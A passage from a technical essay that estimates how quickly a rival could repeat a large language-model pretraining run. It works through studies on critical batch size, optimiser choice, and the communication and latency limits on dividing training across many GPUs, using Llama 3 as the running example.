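OpenAI seems to have faced this choice with GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, competition left OpenAI too little time to do a larger pretraining run of several months and then the later training stages. Epoch believes OpenAI instead put as much compute as it could into the later stages of a smaller model. This is an outside reconstruction, not OpenAI's account.

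Anthropic has warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post about the company's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights better against theft. A month of extra training would push back the release by as much as starting a month late.

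Another reason for short runs, according to Hugging Face, is that teams learn by training models. It expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year, and recommends building a new model every two or three months.

A deadline can also change what a developer trains. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) treats the number of GPUs and the time available as separate limits. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text, it estimates that, with no limit on either, further passes through the text stop being worthwhile after about 214. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that many passes would take about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than four years on Meta's Llama 3 cluster. The estimate of 214 passes extrapolates from a fitted curve and could be well off, but a developer that needs the model in three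 months would have to make fewer passes or find many more GPUs. Extra GPUs can speed up the run by processing larger batches or by splitting the model more finely, but both methods have drawbacks.

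## Experiments on batch size and the number of training steps

Larger batches let a developer use more chips, but they shorten a run only if the model needs fewer steps to reach the same loss. In experiments on small models, the number of steps at first falls in proportion to the increase in batch size, then hardly falls at all, because a larger batch helps only by reducing the noise in the gradient.

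### Gradient noise and the cost of larger batches

Each update uses an estimate of the gradient, because a batch is only a sample of the text the model could learn from. The exact gradient would be an average over all of that text. A recipe and a court ruling produce different gradients, and averaging over more sequences cancels out more of these differences. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size.

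When the batch is small, the update is mostly noise. Doubling the batch halves the gradient's variance, which lets the optimiser move the weights about twice as far at each step, so the model needs about half as many steps. When the batch is very large, any two batches give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic per step but barely improves the update.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula. Suppose the optimiser moves the weights against a gradient estimated from a batch of size B, and the learning rate ε sets how far they move. On average, the loss changes by

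−ε|G|² + ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) ÷ B)

Here G is the exact gradient, H describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move, and Σ describes how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. GᵀHG is the cost of overshooting as the slope changes, and the part divided by B is the damage from noise. At the best ε, the loss falls by

ΔL_max ÷ (1 + B_noise ÷ B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG

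ΔL_max is the progress that a noiseless gradient would allow. B_noise, the gradient noise scale, is the batch size at which a step makes half that progress.

A step that makes half the possible progress has to be followed by another, so a run needs 1 + B_noise ÷ B times the minimum number of steps. Multiplying the steps by the batch size gives the tokens. Averaged over a whole run, the two relations are

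steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit ÷ B)

tokens = E_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss with an infinitely large batch, and E_min is the number of tokens needed with a very small batch. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min ÷ S_min.

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Tokens, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × B_crit | 11 | 1.1 |
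| 0.2 × B_crit | 6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 × B_crit | 3 | 1.5 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 2 × B_crit | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 | 11 |

If a developer starts at B_crit and makes the batch ten times larger, the number of steps falls from 2 times the minimum to 1.1 times, a 1.8-fold reduction, while the number of tokens rises 5.5-fold. With ten times as many chips to keep the time per step constant, the run would be only 1.8 times faster. Starting from a tenth of B_crit, the same increase would cut the steps 5.5-fold and use 1.8 times as many tokens.

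The derivation rests on what McCandlish and colleagues call "many unfounded assumptions". For example, it assumes a perfectly tuned learning rate and a simple optimiser, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the update size separately for each weight. So they tested the formula on image classifiers, image generators, game-playing agents and a language model. They trained each one at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate each time, and counted the steps and examples needed to reach several levels of performance. In most cases the results fitted the formula closely.

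They also measured the gradient noise directly, which takes much less compute than training at every batch size. This measurement predicted the critical batch size to within about an order of magnitude, on tasks where that size ranged from 20 images to more than 10 million observations of the video game Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound, because they lacked the resources to try larger batches. The only language model in the study was a single-layer LSTM, an older design than the Transformer.

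The critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during training. As the loss approaches its minimum, the gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so it takes a larger batch to distinguish the gradient from the noise.

### Data size or model size

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) applied the same formula to Transformers. *Power Lines* (2025), a study of batch size, reports that they measured the critical batch size at small scales and fitted a power law to it as a function of the loss. In their results, the critical batch size depends on the loss and not directly on model size, so a larger model can use a larger batch only because it reaches a lower loss. McCandlish and colleagues had seen the same pattern in LSTMs of different sizes.

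This complicates planning a run, because the loss depends on both the model's size and the amount of text. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated these two effects. They used Adam to train Transformers of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They first trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, and took the loss it reached as its target. They then trained the same model with batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences and counted the steps it took to reach that target.

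The number of steps followed a + b ÷ B, the formula above with a as S_min and b as E_min. Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size more strictly, as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more tokens than perfect scaling would. This is a little over a fifth of B_crit. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, it is about 1.3 million tokens, while B_crit is 5.7 million.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Steps at 256 sequences | Minimum steps (fitted) | Critical batch size at 20% overhead |
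|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 13,193 | 1,294 | 0.38 million tokens |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 23,438 | 1,752 | 0.49 million tokens |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 46,875 | 2,095 | 0.71 million tokens |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 93,750 | 2,460 | 0.97 million tokens |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 187,500 | 3,897 | 1.3 million tokens |

The parameters and the tokens grow together in this table, so it doesn't show which of them raises the critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues ran two more sets of experiments to separate the effects. In one, they kept the text at 3.1 billion tokens and varied the model from 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The critical batch size grew as the 0.087th power of model size, so a model eight times larger could use a batch only 20% larger. In the other, they trained the 302-million-parameter model on between 0.28 and 4 times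 its usual amount of text, and the critical batch size grew as the 0.47th power of the amount of text. Doubling the text therefore raises the critical batch size by 39%, and the run still needs 44% more steps.

They also explain this theoretically. Networks above a certain width all train in nearly the same way, so widening the model further does not raise the critical batch size. For a simple linear regression, they prove that the critical batch size grows with the amount of data when noise is the main source of error.

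The experiments may understate the critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues tuned the training settings one at a time, mostly on the 151-million-parameter model, and tried learning rates about three times apart. Their best runs used the same learning rate at every batch size, although larger batches usually need a higher one. A poorly chosen learning rate makes a large batch look less efficient than it could be. The team also simulated large batches by adding up the gradients of several small ones, so the results are step counts, not timings.

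### Extending the fit to Llama 3

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, restates the fit of Zhang and colleagues as

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens and the batch is also in tokens. For Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives about 36 million tokens per batch, roughly twice the 16.8 million that Meta used.

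The formula's units are in doubt, however. Zhang and colleagues forecast a critical batch size of 4,973 for 100 billion tokens, and the formula produces that number only if D is in millions of tokens and the batch is in sequences of 512 tokens. In those units, the figure for Llama 3 is 27 or 28 million tokens. The two figures are close enough that the choice of units matters less than the length of the extrapolation. The longest run used to fit the formula had 24.6 billion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 600 times as many. The Apple researchers used the formula only for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, and even then chose batches at least 20% below the critical size.

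Zhang and colleagues also fitted the formula for overheads of 10% and 50%. For 15.6 trillion tokens, these fits give batch sizes of about 30 million and 23 million tokens, respectively. Larger batches waste more text, so the batch size for 50% overhead has to be the larger of the two, and the fits can't all be right at this scale.

Subject to those doubts, the fit allows a rough estimate of how much extra compute a rival would need to train in fewer steps. If a batch size of 36 million tokens has 20% overhead, B_crit is about 180 million tokens, and the two formulas give the following estimates.

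| Batch size | Steps | Tokens to reach the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million (Llama 3) | 930,000 | 15.6 trillion |
| 34 million | 500,000 | 16.9 trillion |
| 67 million | 290,000 | 19.6 trillion |
| 168 million | 160,000 | 27.6 trillion |
| No limit | 80,000 | No limit |

Doubling Meta's batch size would almost halve the number of steps and require about 9% more text. A batch ten times as large would cut the steps nearly sixfold but require 77% more text, so the rival would have to find more or repeat what it has. However large the batch, the run would need at least about 80,000 steps, or about 100,000 under the lower reading of the units.

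### How the limit grows with the size of a run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph compare two estimates of how fast the usable batch size grows with training compute, with exponents of 1/6 and 0.33. The second is close to the 0.327 that DeepSeek fitted in 2024, which *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) lists with other published laws. When developers divide compute efficiently between parameters and text, the number of tokens grows roughly as the square root of compute. The exponent of 0.47 in tokens therefore becomes about 0.24 in compute, which is between the two estimates.

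| Exponent in training compute | Growth in batch size for ten times the compute | Growth in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.24 (Zhang and colleagues, converted) | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.33 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

Under any of these exponents, larger runs need more steps, and a developer can't avoid the increase by adding chips. The exponents' estimates diverge as runs grow. A hundredfold increase in compute means 4.6 times as many steps with an exponent of 1/6, and 2.2 times as many with 0.33.

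The DeepSeek law describes the optimal batch size, which differs slightly from the critical batch size. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains that the optimal batch size gives the best model at the end of training, while the critical batch size marks a trade-off between speed and data. In the formula of McCandlish and colleagues, the optimal batch is always the smallest possible one, because every increase requires some extra tokens. Schaipp points out that this conflicts with experiments using AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in which the best batch size grows with the number of tokens. If those experiments are right, increasing the batch up to the optimal size reduces both the number of steps and the loss without using more tokens.

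Schaipp proposes a formula for the final loss that allows for this:

loss = L₀ + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ M^β + c ÷ K^γ

N is the number of parameters, M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps, and the other letters are constants fitted to training results. For a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch lowers the third term but raises the fourth by leaving fewer steps. The optimal batch size balances the two. Because the terms add up, even an infinite batch will miss the target loss if there are so few steps that the last term alone exceeds what the target allows.

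Schaipp fitted the formula to 246 results from a study by Li and colleagues that used nearly a million GPU-hours. The fit gave an optimal batch size of 0.667 × D^0.566, regardless of model size. The next table applies this law and the others on Schaipp's list to Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens.

| Law | Optimal batch size for 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Schaipp | 20 million |
| Li and colleagues | 20 million |
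| *Power Lines* | 28 million, for sequences of 8,192 tokens |
| DeepSeek | 103 million |

Meta's batch of 16.8 million tokens is below all four forecasts. That suggests Meta could have used a somewhat larger batch without wasting text, but the forecasts differ fivefold, so the laws are only a rough guide at this scale. They are also sensitive to the data they are fitted to. When Schaipp fitted a simple power law directly to the best batch sizes and left out the runs with the most tokens, the exponent dropped from 0.584 to 0.468. For Llama 3, this lowers the forecast from about 24 million tokens to 9 million. The new formula was much more stable in the same test. However, when it is fitted to the results of Li and colleagues, L₀ is about zero, which implausibly implies that a large enough model could predict text perfectly.

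### Batch sizes that grow during training

If the critical batch size increases during a run, a fixed batch is too large at the start or too small at the end. Meta and DeepSeek started with smaller batches and raised them later. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during training, using the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, publishes the models' checkpoints and training data.

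The method trains several branches from one checkpoint, each with a different batch size and a learning rate adjusted to match, and compares their losses after 2 billion tokens. The critical batch size is the largest one whose loss is no more than 0.01 worse than that of any smaller batch. For both models, it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. This is, by coincidence, the same as Llama 3's largest batch.

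The gradient noise scale, which the GPT-3 technical report mentions as a guide to batch size, was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size. Merrill and colleagues conclude that it can't reliably predict the critical batch size of language models. Its derivation assumes a simpler optimiser than Adam and a loss that curves equally in all directions. A developer that relied on it could have chosen far too small a batch and taken far more steps than necessary.

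For OLMo's training budget of 600 billion tokens, the fit of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 6 to 8 million tokens, less than half of what Merrill and colleagues measured. The fit covers a whole run, while the measurement covers only 2 billion tokens, or about 120 steps with a batch of 16.8 million tokens. The measurement therefore assumes that a loss that has recovered after 120 steps will stay level for the rest of the run. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a longer test could give a larger critical batch size.

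The plateau also raises a problem for the extrapolation to Llama 3. If the limit stops rising partway through a run, training for longer should not raise it much, but a power law in the number of tokens keeps rising. Merrill and colleagues could not say whether their curve is compatible with the limit growing roughly as the square root of the amount of data.

They tested this in a full run by training the 1-billion-parameter model again, doubling the batch size twice as the measured limit rose and multiplying the learning rate by √2 each time. The model reached a slightly lower loss than the original in 43% fewer steps. The batch reached its maximum of 4,096 documents only at 503 billion tokens, late in the run. If that size had worked throughout, the run would have needed 75% fewer steps.

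### Different optimisers

A larger batch reduces noise, but training would still take at least S_min steps with no noise. In the derivation, S_min depends on the curvature term. A step that is right for gently sloping directions overshoots in steep ones, so the optimiser has to take many short steps. A second-order method, which rescales its updates to allow for curvature, could take longer steps in the gentle directions and need fewer steps overall.

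McCandlish and colleagues suggested in 2018 that second-order methods, which rescale each update, might make large batches more useful. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of a simplified mathematical model in which this kind of rescaling raised the critical batch size. Their own experiments tested momentum, a simpler method that carries part of each update over into the next. With batches of 64 sequences, momentum made little difference to the number of steps, but its advantage grew as the batch doubled. Weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each step, had little effect on the critical batch size.

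Muon is a newer optimiser that adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, so that a few directions don't dominate it. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested a variant that also keeps the overall size of each matrix fixed. A Transformer with 208 million parameters was trained on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000, 512,000, 1 million and 2 million tokens, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each. The best losses for the three smaller batches were within 0.001 of one another, and the loss for the largest was within 0.004 of theirs. Going from the smallest batch to the largest cut the number of steps from about 40,000 to 5,000 with almost no increase in loss.

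That is much better than the results of Zhang and colleagues would suggest. Their 604-million-parameter model trained on a similar amount of text, 12.3 billion tokens. By their fit, it would need about 43% more text with 2 million tokens per batch than with 256,000. A loss difference of 0.004 is equivalent to only roughly 2.5% more text for a run of this length, according to a widely used scaling law that Schaipp quotes.

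Muon may explain some of this gap, but the test did not include Adam at the same four batch sizes, so it can't separate the optimiser's effect from the other differences between the two studies, such as their text, sequence lengths and learning-rate schedules. The conversion from loss to text also relies on a law fitted to other models. All four batches were below the critical size, so the limit for this small model is above 2 million tokens, but its value is unknown. The study leaves the relation between the critical batch size and the number of tokens to future work.

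### Evidence from large runs

The controlled experiments are small compared with frontier runs. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 24.6 billion tokens, the Muon test used 10.4 billion, and the 2019 argument for second-order methods relies on a simplified model. The largest full test of a way to reduce steps was the 1-billion-parameter OLMo run, which increased its batch size during training and used about 600 billion tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Merrill and colleagues measured the limit only with short branches.

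Developers have used much larger batches in real runs, up to 94 million tokens for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and 134 million for Arcee's Trinity Large. The fit of Zhang and colleagues gives critical batch sizes of about 52 million and 38 million tokens for the amounts of text in those two runs. These runs show that developers can train large models with such batches, but measuring how much of the text was wasted would take a second run of the same model with smaller batches.

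If the extrapolated fit were right for Trinity Large, Arcee would have wasted more than a third of the 17 trillion training tokens. Its cluster was small, so it had good reason to avoid waste, and in that case a smaller batch would have let it reach the same loss sooner on the same chips. Unless Arcee badly misjudged the batch size, the critical batch size for this model was probably well above 38 million tokens.

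One possible reason is that Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, in which an average expert learns from only one token in 64, or about 2 million tokens in a batch of 134 million. If the noise in each expert's gradient depends on how many tokens that expert receives, such a model could use a much larger batch effectively than a model like Llama 3, which uses all its weights for every token. None of the batch-size experiments above tested this. A rival repeating Trinity Large could therefore start from Arcee's batch of 134 million tokens and roughly 140,000 steps, but one repeating Llama 3 could not assume that Arcee's batch sizes would work equally well.

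## Calculated limits from communication between chips

Once a developer has chosen a batch size, it can finish training sooner only by dividing each step among more chips. Testing the limit of this approach would take hundreds of thousands of chips, so researchers outside the frontier labs have mostly had to calculate it.

### Four ways to divide a step

Meta used data parallelism to split each batch between 128 copies of the model. At the end of each step, the copies combine their gradients in an all-reduce, an operation that adds up numbers from all the chips and gives every chip the total. Each chip has to receive nearly two numbers for every number in the total, because the chips first exchange numbers to compute the sums and then exchange the results. So each copy of the model receives about twice as many numbers as it has parameters per step, regardless of batch size.

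Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices into blocks and puts each block on a different chip. Each chip then computes only part of each product, so the chips have to combine their parts before the calculation can continue. They do this in every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, and the amount of data they exchange grows with the number of tokens in the batch.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different sets of chips, or stages, which caused the idle time in Meta's run. Each stage sends every token's list of numbers to the next stage, and the gradients come back. These messages are small. To limit the idle time, engineers divide each copy's share of the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. With S stages and m microbatches, each stage is idle for (S − 1) ÷ (S − 1 + m) of the time. With 16 stages, that is 48% for 16 microbatches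 and 19% for 64. In 2024, researchers found a schedule that removes the idle time. Each stage postpones computing the gradients of its own weights, which no other stage needs, until it would otherwise be idle. The schedule needs about twice the memory and at least about twice as many microbatches as stages.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. It puts different experts on different chips and sends each token's activations to the chip that holds its expert. If the token also has to move to another chip for the next layer, one message can make both moves. But if a token uses several experts, as in Trinity Large, the chips also have to combine the experts' results, which takes about as much communication as tensor parallelism.

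Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are no other ways to divide training between chips. A single matrix multiplication can be divided only by its tokens or by the rows and columns of its weights. Any further division has to give chips different multiplications, which belong either to different layers or to different experts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count splitting a long sequence between chips as a kind of data parallelism with extra communication for attention.

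The table applies their formulas to Llama 3 and shows how unequal the communication loads are. The calculations use Meta's arrangement of 128 model copies, 16 pipeline stages and 8 GPUs per block of layers, and assume 16-bit numbers and four tensor-parallel exchanges per layer.

| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Data each GPU receives per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per step | 13 GB |
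| Pipeline parallelism | Each token's numbers | At each boundary between stages | 1 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results of multiplications | Four times per layer | 240 GB |
| Expert parallelism | Each token's numbers | At each layer | None (Llama 3 has no experts) |

The tensor-parallel traffic is manageable only because it stays inside a server. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) lists an H100's bandwidth as 900 gigabytes per second to the other GPUs in its server, over NVIDIA's NVLink, and 100 gigabytes per second to GPUs in other servers. Those figures count both directions, so a GPU can receive at half those rates. Receiving 240 GB takes about half a second over NVLink and would take nearly five seconds over the network, and the whole step lasted about six seconds.

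Combining the methods creates less traffic than pushing any one of them to its limit. Traffic from data and pipeline parallelism grows in proportion to the number of copies or stages, while traffic from tensor parallelism grows only as the square root of the number of blocks, if engineers cut the matrices in both directions. For a cluster 16 times larger, the plan with the least traffic is to double the copies, double the stages and quadruple the blocks. Total traffic then doubles while the arithmetic stays the same. If bandwidth limits the run, the larger cluster works at about half the utilisation and is still about eight times faster, but if latency is the limit, the extra chips do not speed up the run.

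### The latency floor

Some delays do not shrink with the size of the job. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed ever smaller matrix multiplications on an A100 and found that the time stopped falling at about 4.5 microseconds, because a GPU needs that long to start and finish any piece of work. Messages also have a minimum delay. A single message between servers takes about 1 microsecond on InfiniBand, a type of network common in large clusters, and an all-reduce among the eight GPUs of a server takes about 10 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds, which they call t_L, for one multiplication and the exchange that goes with it.

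To count how many of these delays must follow one another, they replace the Transformer with a simpler network. Each of its L layers consists of two weight matrices, one that widens each token's list of numbers and one that narrows it again. The simplification leaves out the step in which attention compares tokens with one another, along with other operations that add little arithmetic. A forward pass then has 2L multiplications in sequence and a backward pass has another 2L, so no cluster can finish a step in less than 4L delays. Over a whole run,

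duration ≥ 4 × L × t_L × (tokens ÷ batch size)

For Llama 3's 126 layers, that means 504 delays per step, or about 4.5 milliseconds. At that rate, its 930,000 full-size steps would take at least 70 minutes. Meta's steps took about 6 seconds each, nearly 1,400 times the minimum, so latency had almost no effect on the actual run.

The estimate is probably too low for Llama 3. With the roughly 1.1 million steps in Meta's run, the floor is 83 minutes. The simplified network also does attention's matrix multiplications in parallel with the others, while Llama 3 finishes attention in each layer before it starts on the rest. That roughly doubles the number of sequential multiplications and raises the floor to nearly three hours.

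A rival could not get close to either figure. To do Llama 3's arithmetic in 70 minutes, it would need about 9 million H100s running at their theoretical peak, and messages would take longer to cross such a cluster. Epoch AI also notes that one common all-reduce method gets slower as the number of servers grows, although a different network layout could avoid this. Still, the floor is low enough that the serial steps themselves leave plenty of room for shorter runs. A rival's chips would be waiting for data long before latency limited the run.

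### The number of chips at which utilisation falls

Doubling the width and height of a block of a weight matrix quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the communication. If a chip's block is too small, the chip finishes its arithmetic before the communication is done and has to wait. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the smallest piece of work that keeps the hardware busy, then count how many such pieces the model contains.

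The calculation treats a server of eight H100s as a single unit, because the links between servers are the slowest part of the system. Each server can do C = 3.96 × 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates per second, where a multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. It can receive B_net = 2.0 × 10¹¹ numbers per second over the network and read B_mem = 6.7 × 10¹² numbers per second from its memory.

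Suppose that a server holds a block with d′ rows and d′ columns and processes b′ tokens at a time. It does two multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, for 6 × d′² × b′ multiply-accumulates. Meanwhile, it receives 8 × d′ × b′ numbers from the servers that hold neighbouring blocks. The arithmetic and the messages take equally long when

d′ = 4C ÷ (3 × B_net) = 26,400

The server's memory sets the minimum for b′. For each microbatch, the server reads the gradients it has accumulated so far and writes back the updated ones, which moves d′² numbers each way. The arithmetic for this update is b′ × d′², so memory keeps up when

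b′ = C ÷ B_mem = 591 tokens

The most servers that can stay busy is the number of pieces of this size. The model has L layers and E experts per layer. The schedule without idle time needs about 2L microbatches for each copy of the model, so the batch of b tokens is enough for b ÷ (2 × L × E × b′) copies. Each expert's matrices divide into N_p ÷ (2 × L × E × d′²) blocks, where N_p is the number of parameters. Multiplying these together gives

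N = (b × N_p) ÷ (4 × L × E × d′² × b′)

For Llama 3, b is 16.8 million tokens, N_p is 405 billion, L is 126 and E is 1. The formula gives about 32,700 servers, or 262,000 GPUs, 16 times as many as Meta used. The servers would hold about 113 copies of the model, each spread over 126 stages, with two or three servers per stage. They would finish the run's arithmetic in 1.7 days at their peak rate, or 4.2 days at Meta's MFU of 41%. This is a rough calculation from the published formula, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do not give a figure for Llama 3.

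The same result has a simpler form. One multiplication of the smallest efficient size takes a server about 104 microseconds, and each server does 12L of them per step, so

duration = 12 × L × (tokens ÷ batch size) × 104 microseconds

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a wider model with the same number of layers and steps needs more servers but takes no longer to train. The formula has the same form as the one for the latency floor, but with 104 microseconds in place of 9 and three times as many sequential multiplications, so it gives a time about 35 times longer.

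The real time could be longer. The early steps use small batches that can't keep as many chips busy, and counting them raises the estimates to about 2 and 5 days. The microbatch of 591 tokens is a more serious problem. Meta trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so servers would have to split each sequence into about 14 parts and exchange data for attention, which the simplified network omits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge that this makes their results optimistic. If engineers kept every sequence whole, the formula would put the limit at about 19,000 GPUs, only slightly more than Meta had.

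But engineers do know how to split sequences. For the last part of pretraining, Meta lengthened its sequences to 131,072 tokens and split each one 16 ways, and the rate per GPU fell only from 400 to 380 TFLOP/s. Each part still had 8,192 tokens, though, so this is weak evidence about parts of 591 tokens. The number of GPUs that could train Llama 3 efficiently is therefore between 19,000 and 262,000, depending largely on how much splitting sequences slows each GPU.

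Adding chips beyond that point would still shorten the run, as long as bandwidth was the limit. By the paper's estimates, utilisation would fall in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so quadrupling the cluster would make the run 2.5 to 2.8 times faster. A rival that cared only about speed might accept the lower utilisation.

### Limits for a run of fixed length

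Erdil and Schneider-Joseph mainly studied how large a run could get if it had to finish within three months. They assume that developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The amount of arithmetic in a run then grows as the square of the model's size, while the number of steps grows in proportion to it. For a given number of layers and batch size, a developer with twice as long can therefore do a run with four times as much arithmetic.

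For a model with 100 layers trained on batches of 4 million tokens, the paper finds that utilisation on H100s begins to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Latency rules out training runs much larger than 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, even with unlimited chips. Only the three-month row of the table comes from the paper, and the other rows apply its formulas to shorter runs.

| Run length | Largest run at good utilisation (FLOP) | Largest run that latency allows (FLOP) |
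|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 1 month | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 week | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 day | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁷ |

This limit matters more for a short run than for a three-month one. By these formulas, a run the size of Grok 3, at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take at least about 12 days with a batch of 4 million tokens, unless it lost efficiency. With Meta's batch of 16.8 million tokens, the minimum would fall to about three days.

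A simulation tested the formulas with more detail, such as the different levels of memory inside a GPU and the slower speed of chips when they run hot. For a given model and cluster, it tries every way of combining the four kinds of parallelism and picks the fastest. It then looks for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. For H100s, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when the training run reached 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which matches the formula. For the older A100s, the limit was 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The H100 spends more of its time waiting for data because NVIDIA increased its arithmetic speed by more than its bandwidth.

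These limits depend heavily on how batch size and depth grow with the size of the run. Both formulas contain the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so a batch four times larger allows a run 16 times larger. The baseline simulation assumes that the batch grows as the 1/6th power of training compute. With the faster growth measured by DeepSeek, the limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. With the growth measured by Zhang and colleagues, it rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

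Meta's choices for Llama 3 provide a small test of the assumptions. For a run with Llama 3's compute, the baseline rule gives a batch of about 9 million tokens, a little over half of what Meta used. The depth rule, which comes from models DeepMind trained in 2022, gives 120 layers, and Llama 3 has 126. DeepSeek and Arcee have since trained with batches of around 100 million tokens, though on mixture-of-experts models, for which the simulation already allows larger batches. The baseline therefore looks conservative on batch size and about right on depth.

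A developer could also build a wider model with fewer layers, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce the model's quality. This would not help a rival trying to repeat someone else's run, because changing the model's shape changes the recipe.

Better hardware raises the limit less than larger batches do. In the simulation, cutting every latency tenfold raises it from 2 × 10²⁸ to 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and connecting all the GPUs at NVLink speed raises it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both raises it much further, to 5 × 10³¹, because either improvement alone leaves the other bottleneck in place. The researchers think a tenfold cut in latency is perhaps the most that engineers could achieve without a very different technology.

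The simulation's biggest omission is that its GPUs never break down or slow down, while a real cluster of hundreds of thousands loses some every day. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this problem difficult but probably manageable. The simulation also mostly ignores the network's layout, and assumes that chips can do much of their communication while they calculate and that tokens spread evenly over the experts.

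The simulation can give answers that are far from practical. Erdil and Besiroglu used a public version of it to estimate how large a run could have been in 2012 on the GTX 580, a gaming GPU with 3 gigabytes of memory. The result was 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, several times the compute used to train GPT-4, on 16 million GPUs split 1,024 ways by data, 32 by layers and 512 by blocks. They had to guess the latencies, and nobody could have kept 16 million gaming cards working together for three months. Results like this are upper limits set by the chips' speed and links.

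### Rack-scale systems

Since the paper came out, NVIDIA has begun selling the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs instead of 8. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts the rack's peak speed at 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 8-bit numbers, which makes each GPU about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Each GPU's share of the bandwidth out of the rack is 50 gigabytes per second, the same as in Meta's Llama 3 cluster. The new chips therefore have less bandwidth to the rest of the cluster relative to their computing speed, but far more of the traffic can stay within a rack.

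Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had considered a similar case, the H100 SuperPOD, which extends NVLink to many servers. Tensor parallelism could then use many more chips, and each copy of the model would have enough chips to hold its weights in small, fast on-chip memory. The bandwidth limit for a three-month run rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP, far above the latency limit, so latency became the limiting factor.

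An NVL72 cluster would probably move the limit for Llama 3 in the same direction. If each rack handled one layer of one copy of the model, the rack's memory bandwidth would make the smallest efficient microbatch about 625 tokens, much as before, and Meta's batch would keep about 13,400 racks busy. Those racks contain nearly a million GPUs, which would finish the arithmetic in a little over four hours at their peak 16-bit rate. Each multiplication would take about 11 microseconds, close to the 9 microseconds of latency, so the run could take eight hours if the chips could not do other work during the delays.

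This estimate relies on several idealised assumptions, and no measured run supports it. It requires splitting sequences into the same tiny pieces as the H100 estimate, and the gradient exchange would take several milliseconds of a step lasting about 17 milliseconds. Still, it suggests that on rack-scale hardware, a rival with enough chips would be limited by the difficulty of splitting sequences, or by failures, before it was limited by link bandwidth.

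### Measurements from real clusters

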